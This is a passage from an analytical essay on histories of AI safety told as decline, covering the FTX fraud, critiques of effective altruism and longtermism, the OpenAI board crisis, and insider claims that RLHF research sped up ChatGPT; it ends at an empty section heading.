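# Histories of AI Safety as a Story of Decline, from FTX to the AI Companies

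## The events and the question

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm, up to human extinction, from advanced artificial intelligence. It began in the early 2000s with a couple of small institutes. By 2026 people were working on it in the largest AI companies, government bodies and dozens of non-profits. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits have come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good.

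Since 2022 many critics, some of them longtime insiders, have told the history of AI safety as a decline, but they disagree about where it ends. Some end the story with the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the movement's largest donors. Others end it with the failed attempt in 2023 to remove the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, or with the growth of OpenAI and its rivals into some of the most valuable firms in the world. Historians have long warned against Whig history, the cheerful version of this kind of story, in which the past seems to exist to produce the present. The question is whether the stories of decline make the same mistake in reverse. The answer depends on what people knew before each disaster, how much of the field the chosen endings describe, and whether events could have gone another way.

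### The chronology

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within a few years he had concluded that such an AI might well kill everyone, and the institute became the first organisation devoted to making AI safe. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, including AI. Oxford closed it in April 2024.

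Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. In an early mission statement, it promised to build safe AGI and spread the benefits widely, and said it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers. Anthropic started in 2021. Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line*, names the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former OpenAI executives, as its founders. Writers on AI call these three companies, and the few others that build the most capable models, frontier labs.

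In February 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, the exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had started in 2019, opened a grant-making arm called the Future Fund. The fund's team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023) relayed a Reuters report that some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and that others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

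The bankruptcy resulted from theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, Bankman-Fried misappropriated billions of dollars of customers' deposits between 2019 and 2022. He moved the money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he had also founded, and spent it on investments, property and political donations while telling customers that their deposits were safe. The fraud had therefore been going on for at least two years when the Future Fund opened, so the fund could not have caused it. This timing does not rule out the influence of ideas that Bankman-Fried took up as a student.

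A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts in November 2023, and a Manhattan court sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024). An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

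The OpenAI board crisis lasted five days. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mira Murati served as interim chief executive until 19 November, followed by Emmett Shear until Altman returned on 21 November. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a contemporary account, Murati pressed for Altman's return while holding the post.

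By late 2026 the labs were commercial firms on a scale few people had imagined in 2015. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than nine million paying business users, and in November Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) covered the company's latest funding round. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

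### How the three movements overlap

People in the field do not fully agree on what "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start with the simplest definition: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That would include work on biased hiring software and faulty medical tools. They argue that this definition, though appealing, conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their own work. In the histories of decline, "AI safety" nearly always refers to the narrower community that formed around the fear of catastrophe from advanced AI. A separate community, usually known as AI ethics, studies the harms caused by present systems, and some of the sharpest critics come from it.

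Effective altruism began around 2010, about a decade after the first AI safety institute. Its Oxford founders, including the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, at first mostly urged people to give to charities that could show how much good each pound did, such as those that fight malaria. One early proposal was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job in order to donate the pay. According to the FTX Future Fund (2022) at its launch, Bankman-Fried adopted this plan at 20 and went into trading because of it.

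Longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Its proponents argue that future people count as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them if humanity survives, and that some things done this century may determine whether it does. If they are right, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable, and anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction has a reason to make AI a high priority. This argument is the main reason effective altruists came to fund AI safety.

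A person who expects dangerous AI within twenty years can care about it for the sake of people already alive, without holding any view about the year 10,000. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare and stay out of AI altogether. In March 2022, the forum post *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* roughly estimated that longtermist causes received about 30% of all effective altruist giving, and predicted that the Future Fund would increase longtermist giving sharply. Even so, by that estimate, most of the movement's money went to other causes in the year FTX collapsed.

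Writers often tell the history of AI safety as the history of effective altruism or of the AI companies, mainly because the same people and money appear in all three. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Much of it came from effective altruists, who supplied the web forums where researchers posted their work, the careers advice that sent students into the field, and prizes and grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the movement, made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, and FTX bought a stake in Anthropic. Two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman had ties to effective altruism.

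The Future Fund brought all of this together in one small office. Its stated purpose was the longtermist one of improving humanity's long-term prospects, and its areas of interest included the "safe development of artificial intelligence". MacAskill was on the team, as was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later took a safety job at OpenAI. The launch announcement named four people as the foundation's main sources of money: Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried, and the other three pleaded guilty. The fund was also interested in pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. *Future Fund*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of effective altruism, estimates that it made grants worth around $100 million across all its areas of interest before it shut. A journalist who first met AI safety through the FTX story might understandably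 mistake the fund for a small version of the whole field.

### Whig history and declension

Whig history is the practice of selecting and judging past events by how far they led to a present that the historian approves of. The name comes from British writers who told their country's past as steady progress towards parliamentary government, with heroes who helped and villains who resisted. Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, made the phrase a term of criticism in 1931.

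In a declension narrative, the historian describes the past as a decline from a better or more hopeful start to a bad end. Historians of Puritan New England popularized the term, because preachers there often judged each generation less pious than the founders. A declension narrative can be true.

Both kinds of story depend on the event the historian chooses as the ending, because it gives the earlier events their meaning. In early November 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. The same week, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and launched a state institute to test advanced models. About two weeks later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then lost the fight that followed. A historian who ends the story that month can close it on a crime, on a defeat, or on the moment when governments took up a worry once held by a few people on the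 internet. Each ending changes how the previous twenty years look. For example, the same facts about Bostrom's institute can make it look like the origin of a scandal or an early warning.

### Four strengths of claim

A critic who writes that effective altruism "led to" FTX could be making any of four claims. Here they are from weakest to strongest, each with a made-up sentence that a critic might write.

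1. The earlier movement was connected with the bad outcome. "Well-known effective altruists ran the fund through which Bankman-Fried gave his money away."
2. The movement made the outcome easier. "Investors relaxed around a man who said he was giving it all to charity, and the fraud lasted longer as a result."
3. The movement had a standing tendency towards such an outcome. "Tell thousands of ambitious students to get rich for the good of the world, and every so often one of them will steal."
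4. The movement was bound to end there. "Had Bankman-Fried never been born, effective altruism would still have finished in a fraud like FTX."

Documents can settle the first. The names on the Future Fund's launch announcement are enough to show that the example is true, and nobody disputes it. But a connection with FTX is little evidence of blame, since the researchers who were trying to return their grants also had one.

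The second claim is a counterfactual. To support it, a critic has to say how the fraud would have gone if Bankman-Fried had been just another crypto billionaire. There is evidence on both sides. Investors and reporters did pay attention to the philanthropy. But Celsius, a crypto lender that collapsed a few months before FTX and whose founder pleaded guilty to fraud, had drawn in billions of dollars with no help from effective altruism.

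The third claim is about a rate, so one case, however large, is poor evidence for it. A critic would want to know what share of the people who set out to earn to give turned to crime, compared with other people in similar jobs. Without those figures, the critic needs a convincing account of how some feature of the ideas or the institutions would push people toward crime again.

The fourth claim is the hardest to defend, because its defender has to show that the outcome would have survived any realistic change to the story, such as a different donor, a more suspicious board, or a crypto crash in 2020. The phrase "a fraud like FTX" is also somewhat vague. If it means an eight-billion-dollar theft by a major donor, the claim is bold and probably false. If it means any disgrace at some point, the claim is much easier to defend, but it is also true of most large movements, so we learn little from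 it about this one.

The order is a little less tidy than the numbering suggests, because the second and third claims can each be true when the other is false. A movement could tend to produce fraudsters even if Bankman-Fried would have been one anyway, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A movement can also help one crook, through bad luck or a particular person's poor judgement, without regularly helping crooks.

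Many critics of AI safety do not make the fourth claim. They argue that the movement's habits made a disaster easier or more likely, and some say that things might have gone differently. Others use words such as "culmination" or "no accident", which suggest inevitability without committing the writer to it, and a headline may be stronger than the article beneath it. Readers therefore have to check what each text asserts. The movement's defenders have to do the same, because showing that FTX was avoidable answers a critic who called it inevitable, but not one who said only that effective altruists had made it easier.

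## Outside critics who see FTX and the labs as the movement's true character

In some of the harshest histories of AI safety, critics say they think effective altruism and longtermism suited people with wealth and power from the start, and that FTX and the commercial labs only made this easier to see. These histories therefore don't describe a decline. Pointing to the founders' good intentions does little to answer these critics, who often grant them. But the critics have to show that the bad outcomes came from the ideas, and not merely from people who happened to hold them.

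Alice Crary, a philosopher, blames the movement's moral theory. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian, trace the effort to build AGI to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. David Z. Morris, a financial journalist, uses their work to explain the fraud at FTX. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote the first major profile of OpenAI, describes the role of similar ideas inside the company. Torres was a longtermist for many years, so "outside" here includes people who left the movement.

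### A fault in the moral theory

After FTX collapsed, many commentators complained that the movement had flattered its rich donors and never asked where their money came from. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) calls this complaint "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete". She thinks an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA". If she is right, the movement would have served the rich even if all its donors had been honest.

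Crary's argument starts with how effective altruists measure good. They compare actions by how much wellbeing each produces, from a detached standpoint that counts a unit of wellbeing equally wherever it falls. This works tolerably well for a single measurable project, such as handing out medicine. Crary thinks it fails for injustice, because nobody can see what is wrong with how a particular group is treated without knowing the history and institutions behind that treatment. People who rely on the method therefore tend to recommend whatever they can do within the present economy. Longtermism adds trillions of possible future people to the comparison, which makes most present suffering look small. Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, but not, she says, any deep change in how economies are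 organised.

Crary thinks the movement's appeal to rich donors explains its growth better than the quality of its arguments does. If billionaires are choosing among moral philosophies, they will give more to the ones that don't challenge them. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be a hypocrite, and Crary accepts that many longtermists are sincere.

She calls the suspicions against Bankman-Fried "a sideshow to the main event", since the corruption she has in mind would remain if longtermists obeyed every law. Of the four strengths of claim, she makes only the weakest about FTX, that the movement had a connection with it. She makes a stronger claim about the movement's service to wealth, writing that effective altruism "veers towards" policies that do not threaten the status quo, which describes a standing tendency. She also calls longtermism's corruption "inseparable" from the way its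 followers put its ideas into practice. Here she is judging the movement's ordinary work, and does not predict that it had to end in any particular event. FTX adds hardly any support to a charge of this kind, which would be no weaker if FTX had been honest.

Some effective altruists reply that they could in principle evaluate protest movements, or use the kinds of evidence that sociologists use. Crary answers that their detached method would make them misread what they found. The movement's grant record is mixed. The New Republic, in a hostile article soon after FTX's collapse, conceded that Open Philanthropy had given money to non-profits interested in the root causes of social problems. Such grants are compatible with a tendency to leave the economic system alone, but they are hard to reconcile with Crary's stronger view that the movement lacks the means to see what is wrong with that system.

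### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

Gebru and Torres look for the fault in the movement's family tree. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism:** the first organised transhumanist movement, most active in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism:** AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
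- **Cosmism:** our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer it.
- **Rationalism:** a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
- **Effective altruism and longtermism.**

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation in 2023, Torres explains that the acronym began as a convenience, because the two were writing a paper about AGI and kept having to list the same affiliations for the same people. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

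The historical argument starts about a century ago, with early eugenicists who wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. Some of them wanted to go beyond perfecting humans and proposed a superior species to come after us. According to Torres, this was the beginning of transhumanism. From the 1970s, genetic engineering suggested a way to create such a species without selective breeding, and enthusiasts later added nanotechnology and AI. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI in the 2000s, openly wanted to create posthuman minds. Gebru says she expected a loose link between eugenics and AGI and was surprised by how direct it was.

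Gebru and her co-author summarise their finished paper on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page for her research institute, DAIR. They argue that the framework that "motivates much of this goal", building AGI, has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. "As a result", they write, racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. "Much of" leaves room for other motives, such as money, so they are claiming that the ideologies helped start the AGI race. They also claim that these origins create a lasting tendency towards discriminatory systems, but neither claim implies inevitability. Globaia, which has turned the paper's data into a guide for general readers, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are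 to them.

Ancestry alone is weak evidence. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were leading eugenicists who also created much of modern statistics, and people still use the correlation coefficient. Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that the old attitudes survived and changed what people built. Torres has collected examples of the attitudes, including longtermists who cite Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, highlights another example from Gebru and Torres's paper, in which the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a way of scoring people's long-term usefulness based partly on IQ. The evidence that these attitudes shaped products is weaker. Gebru's own best-known research found that facial recognition worked poorly on non-white faces, and much of her work attributes such failures to the data that engineers feed into a system,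 which would produce the same faults at a company with no opinion about posthumans.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym helps outsiders see what apparent enemies have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to decide much of humanity's future. But Brennan says Torres wrongly assumes that anyone who holds one of the bundle's beliefs holds the rest, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance the species or settle the galaxy. Gebru herself says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, did not belong to the bundle before they began warning about AI. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner. Even if she is right about that, people with a different intellectual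 background can evidently come to share the worry.

### Expected value

The argument that the movement's doctrine led to fraud starts with expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose £10,000 can either cure ten people for certain or pay for research with a 2% chance of curing 1,000. The research has an expected value of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 cures, twice that of the treatment, although it has a 98% chance of curing nobody.

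Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) includes a calculation that MacAskill published in 2013 to compare two careers. One graduate works for a charity, while the other gets rich and donates enough to employ two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the first graduate's. MacAskill also assumed that half of the first graduate's good work would have happened anyway, because somebody else would have taken the job. The donor therefore achieves 2 × 10 = 20 units of good, forty times the charity worker's half a unit. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary. The calculation, as she reports it, also leaves out any harm done while getting rich, which matters more for the argument about FTX.

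Expected-value calculations give stranger results when human survival is at stake. A review of Michael Lewis's biography of Bankman-Fried in the London Review of Books describes a hypothetical project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity. With about eight billion people alive, its expected value is eight lives. Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If they all count, the same chance is worth 10<sup>49</sup> lives, and the 1.3 billion people now living in poverty count for almost nothing by comparison. Torres fears that someone who takes such numbers literally could excuse almost any crime.

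Brennan answers that hardly anyone takes these cases literally. Philosophers in the movement treat them as paradoxes and try to find out what has gone wrong in them. People who work on AI safety also tend to think that catastrophe is fairly likely this century. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 800 million living people, which is enough to justify the work without considering the far future. But Brennan admits that effective altruists have no agreed rule for when to stop following an argument to its conclusion, and that they get uncomfortable when asked about it. Critics can fairly reply that such a limit depends on the good sense of whoever does the calculation.

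Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk is a more practical worry. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything you have and a 49% chance of losing it all has an expected value of 1.02 times your stake (0.51 × 2), so a person who cares only about expected value will keep accepting it. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times the original stake, but the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 840. Morris recounts that the judge at Bankman-Fried's sentencing warned about people "willing to flip a coin" on the continued existence of life on Earth.

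### Earning to give, and the people who gave

Earning to give applied this arithmetic to the choice of career. Over lunch in 2012, MacAskill recommended it to Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quotes a journalist's view that the lunch changed the course of Bankman-Fried's life. Critics object that the advice attracts people who already want to be rich and gives them a moral reason to become richer. MacAskill's allowance for what would have happened anyway can also reduce the harm attributed to a job, since a banker can say that another banker would have done the same deal.

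The movement's defenders point out that it did set limits. According to Brennan, 80,000 Hours, the careers charity MacAskill co-founded, consistently advised people against harmful jobs. Brennan also thinks Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried worked before he went into crypto, is at worst useless. This fairly answers the charge that effective altruists told people to earn money by any means, but it does not help much with a job that looks harmless at first and becomes criminal later.

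A movement that asks people to give as much as they can may come to depend on the few who can give most. Hao describes how Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and then the Future Fund helped push annual spending on AI safety above $100 million in 2021 and 2022, from an average of less than $50 million over the previous seven years. Crary notes that the Future Fund gave millions to organisations linked to MacAskill while he was advising it. But universities, museums and large charities also depend on rich donors, and Crary herself says that effective altruism shares its undemocratic influence with other big foundations. This dependence made the movement vulnerable to a bad donor, but no more so than many institutions that don't reason about expected value.

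The critics also object to the movement's silence about where its money came from. The New Republic calls effective altruism a "gospel of wealth", after the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who thought that a millionaire could spend society's surplus more wisely than society could. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru similarly says that longtermists tell billionaires to save humanity rather than to stop being billionaires, which allows someone like Elon Musk to regard racial discrimination in his own factory as a small matter.

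MacAskill responded publicly that fraud broke the movement's principles. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed MacAskill along with everybody else, and he posted passages from his book *What We Owe the Future* on the importance of not doing harm. The New Republic replied that MacAskill objects to Ponzi schemes but not to low wages, union busting or the other ordinary ways of making a billion dollars. This seems largely right about what the movement chose to discuss. But the criticism is about the movement's silence on capitalism, whereas FTX customers lost their money to theft. Whether effective altruists kept quiet about the theft depends on what they knew of Bankman-Fried, whose ethics some of them had debated as early as 2018.

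### The step to fraud

Another calculation, with invented figures, shows the final step. The owner of an exchange can secretly invest customers' deposits, with a 90% chance of earning $1 billion for charity without the customers noticing and a 10% chance of losing them $8 billion. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = +$0.1 billion, so the theft looks worthwhile. If the chance of failure is 12%, the expected value is 0.88 − 0.96 = −$0.08 billion, and the theft looks wrong. A change of two percentage points reverses the verdict, and the owner who chooses the estimate also wants the money. Project Syndicate's *The Strange Case of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, published during the trial, draws on Lewis's biography to present the alleged fraud as this kind of gamble, one that failed.

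Torres and Morris both think that longtermism helped Bankman-Fried to take that step. The subheading of Torres's article is "I'm not surprised that longtermism led to fraud, corruption and disaster", but the text is more careful. Torres writes there that longtermism "may have led him to believe" that a little fraud was acceptable, and that critics had expected some serious harm but not this one in particular. Torres also makes a claim about the doctrine's standing tendency, that it contains everything needed to justify an atrocity except a suitable emergency and a person who takes it seriously.

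Morris interprets the fraud using Gebru and Torres's concept of the TESCREAL bundle. He argues that FTX was about "much more than just one man's criminal actions", because longtermism gave Bankman-Fried a way to rationalise theft and effective altruism gave him friends, staff and respectability. Both suggest that the movement made the fraud easier. Morris says the collapse shows "what happens when" corrupting ideologies "find rich soil in the brains and spirits of privileged sociopaths". This describes a general tendency, but one that requires a sociopath, and he does not claim that effective altruism would have ended in fraud without Bankman-Fried. He also calls TESCREALism a path back to the death camps, a prediction that goes far beyond anything one financial fraud could support. He has doubts about part of the theory he borrows, and describes the link that Gebru and Torres draw between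 eugenics and plans for humanity's expansion as "maybe strained".

Effective altruists have a direct answer to the invented calculation in favor of fraud. Brennan writes that they universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. The passages in MacAskill's book are better evidence than condemnation after the collapse, which was easy to give, because the book came out in the summer of 2022, while Bankman-Fried was still widely admired. The calculation also leaves out the damage to every other charity and to public trust. When that damage is counted, fraud is usually a bad choice even for someone who cares only about expected value.

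Torres and Crary suspect that the book presents a version of the movement's views meant for the public. Both point out that MacAskill defends a mild longtermism there and a much stronger version in his academic work. A reader who knew the academic work might have taken the book's warnings less seriously. But nobody has shown that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way about the deposits, which weakens the theory. Torres does have evidence that Bankman-Fried was a committed longtermist, since Bankman-Fried told the *New Yorker* in 2022 that he had never been interested in helping the global poor. Still, he could have been sincere about where the money should go and have stolen it for ordinary reasons.

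Bankman-Fried's own words give evidence both for and against his sincerity. Days after the collapse he told a reporter from Vox, in messages that The New Republic quotes, that talking about ethics was "what reputations are made of". The New Republic concluded that his philosophy was irrelevant. Morris argues at length in his book *Stealing The Future* that he was a true believer. Beck (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, thinks Morris's best evidence is Bankman-Fried's speech at his sentencing, where he defended his conduct when he could have begged for mercy. But Beck says of the philosophy that Morris "does not succeed in showing that it was the dominant influence", and suggests that a gambler's temperament may explain as much. He also notes that Bankman-Fried now praises Donald Trump from prison while seeking a pardon, which makes his earlier convictions look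 less firm.

The doctrine may have given Bankman-Fried a motive if he believed in it, but it could only have given him cover if he was pretending, so the critics cannot claim both. If he was pretending, the fraud is better evidence of how easily effective altruists trusted a rich man than of where their ideas lead. Beck's comparison with Elizabeth Holmes also counts against treating the doctrine as the main cause. Holmes, who ran the blood-testing company Theranos and went to prison for fraud, also thought her company would save lives, and she had no connection with effective altruism.

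### The same pattern in the labs

Gebru soon shifted the argument from FTX to AI. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, she complained that writers were scrutinising the movement over crypto and overlooking its influence on AI research. Beck notes that FTX also had a financial link to Anthropic, having bought a stake in the company with $500 million of customers' money.

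In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru describes a cycle in which each new group thinks that only its own members can be trusted to save humanity, and each attempt to build AGI safely adds another company to the race. DeepMind took early money from Musk and Peter Thiel and set out to build AGI. When Google bought it, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI to build AGI safely. When OpenAI grew close to Microsoft, some of its staff left to found Anthropic. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and, she says, announced a new AI company the next day. He actually registered the company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter and announced it in July, but these dates support her argument just as well. She calls the ideology behind this cycle a secular religion that "aligns very well with large corporations".

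She says this happens "every few years", which is a claim about a tendency. She has better evidence for it than there is for a tendency towards fraud, because FTX is a single case, while several labs were founded on similar reasoning. The labs are not independent cases, however, since Musk was involved in three of them and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Hao's *Empire of AI* tells OpenAI's story at length. It opens with the board's attempt to remove Altman, then goes back to the company's beginnings, so readers meet the power struggle before the ideals. FTX takes up only a small part of one chapter, on effective altruism's arrival in San Francisco. Hao writes that the collapse would be "to many a symptom of the rot that had festered in the movement". She attributes this view of FTX to others but asserts the rot herself, illustrating it with the movement's dogmatism, its closed social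 life and a growing number of sexual harassment allegations. In her own voice, she claims only that the movement and FTX were connected, and she never explains how these problems would produce a fraud.

She goes further on OpenAI, writing that the movement's brand of AI safety was in the company's "DNA" from the beginning. She describes how people on the movement's web forums urged one another to take jobs at the labs. Some of the safety research they did there later became the basis of OpenAI's products. In her telling, those who feared AGI and those who longed for it both assumed that it was coming and that people like themselves should control it. These points support the claim that the movement made the commercial labs easier to build.

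The best reply comes from a sympathetic reader, Deck (2025), whose *The True Threat of OpenAI* summarises Hao's thesis that the company resembles a colonial empire, taking data, water and cheap labour from poorer countries and justifying this with talk of benefiting humanity. One worker in Kenya, paid less than $13 a day, had to review thousands of sexually violent texts a month to help train OpenAI's filters. But Deck points out that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix pursued growth in much the same way for two decades. They did so without help from longtermists, and a company can pursue growth without a theory about the far future. The movement's ideas are more useful for explaining why anyone thought AGI was worth building in 2015, when few investors expected to make money from it.

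Hao does not think OpenAI had to turn out as it did. In Deck's summary, the company chose to gather enormous datasets when it could have worked on better data or better methods, and the rest of the industry followed. In her epilogue, "How the Empire Falls", Hao argues for smaller models built for particular tasks, fair wages for the people who label data, and an AI industry that does not need data centres on the present scale. If OpenAI could also have taken these options, the blame for its course lies mainly with the people who ran it, and much less with a doctrine that some of them had adopted.

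## Insiders who say AI safety built the race it feared

Some of the harshest critics of AI safety are insiders who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. They think their own community, which formed to prevent this, helped start a race to build such AI. Gebru and Torres say that the AI companies are carrying out an aim that was bad from the beginning. The insiders think the aim was good and that their colleagues betrayed it, so their account, unlike Gebru and Torres's, is one of decline.

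Yudkowsky argued years ago that the few people who took AGI seriously before 2015 had begun to cooperate, and that OpenAI's launch destroyed this cooperation by making AGI a prize for whoever got it first. He wrote that nothing else Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had done could make up for the harm to humanity's chances of survival. This account mostly blames a rich newcomer. But Yudkowsky himself had introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their early backer, so the safety community had helped one AGI company before OpenAI existed.

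In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) blames the AI safety community. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and his sequence of posts about the past decade is partly a confession. While writing it, he found that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post about the community's reluctance to criticise the AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

### The opposite of the goal

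"Alignment" is the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and an AI's "capabilities" are what it can do. The community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. In an invented example, researchers need another 20 years to solve alignment but dangerous AI is 15 years away, which leaves them five years short. A real advance in alignment that saves them one year but brings dangerous AI three years closer widens the gap to seven years (19 − 12).

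Ngo thinks safety researchers made several discoveries of this kind. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". One reason he gives is that people can nearly always imagine a future in which the research they want to do helps. The other is that hardly anyone in the community objected to such reasoning, because people were afraid to criticise the powerful and made a point of assuming good faith.

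He is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend "can't be trusted with great power", and that the same is true of a community that fails to hold them to account. This is the third of the four strengths of claim, a standing tendency. He does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world.

One reader objected to Ngo's use of "pessimized", arguing that a group has pessimized a goal only if the goal would have fared better had the group done nothing at all. Effective altruists would have achieved more for farm animals if none of them had worked on AI, but nobody would say that they made things worse for animals. The same reader found the charge more plausible against Anthropic's founders than against the whole community. The objection is serious because Ngo's term seems to require judging what would have happened without the safety researchers, and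 he thinks nobody can do that reliably.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Much of the story concerns Paul Christiano, who argued in the 2010s that AGI might come from familiar techniques, without any new insight into intelligence, and that researchers could therefore start learning to align it. Ngo thinks this prediction has proved right. He is much more critical of Christiano's next move, joining OpenAI and working on projects that others there wanted for different reasons.

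The most important of these was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model gives several answers to the same question, and people say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published the method in 2017, after using it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. They saw it as a first step towards "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

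According to Ngo, researchers rarely took the next step. The later papers applied RLHF to language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word, and he thinks a farsighted person who only wanted better products would have done little differently.

Amodei also wanted larger models, and told Hao in 2019 that he needed one strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 powerful chips, at a time when a doctoral student at a top university might have felt lucky to have ten. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this inside OpenAI, but has found no public criticism by Christiano from his years there. People who respected Christiano could therefore take his presence as a reason to trust OpenAI.

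WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, is perhaps the clearest case of a safety argument being used to support a product. In 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, suggested that a model would be more honest if it could look things up, which persuaded several people who cared about alignment to work on WebGPT. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone close to the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another OpenAI researcher replied to Ngo's post that the honesty argument had been obviously weak, and recalled telling everyone involved this at the time.

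Christiano has defended RLHF in writing, and thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this suspicious because the defence leaves out a contrary result. OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But the small model was trained on the preferences of the same raters who judged it, and Ngo later accepted that allowing for this might shrink its advantage a lot. People still disagree about how much RLHF hastened ChatGPT.

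A reader then pointed out that Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, had publicly praised a follow-up paper in which OpenAI used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. Ngo had not expected this. Another reader explained that Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the researchers had predicted how the method would break down under too much pressure, and had measured it. Even so, Ngo said the news moved him a little towards thinking RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight. This matters for the whole sequence, because it is much harder to accuse people of fooling themselves if their sternest critic could see the point of the work.

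### How it spread to DeepMind and Anthropic

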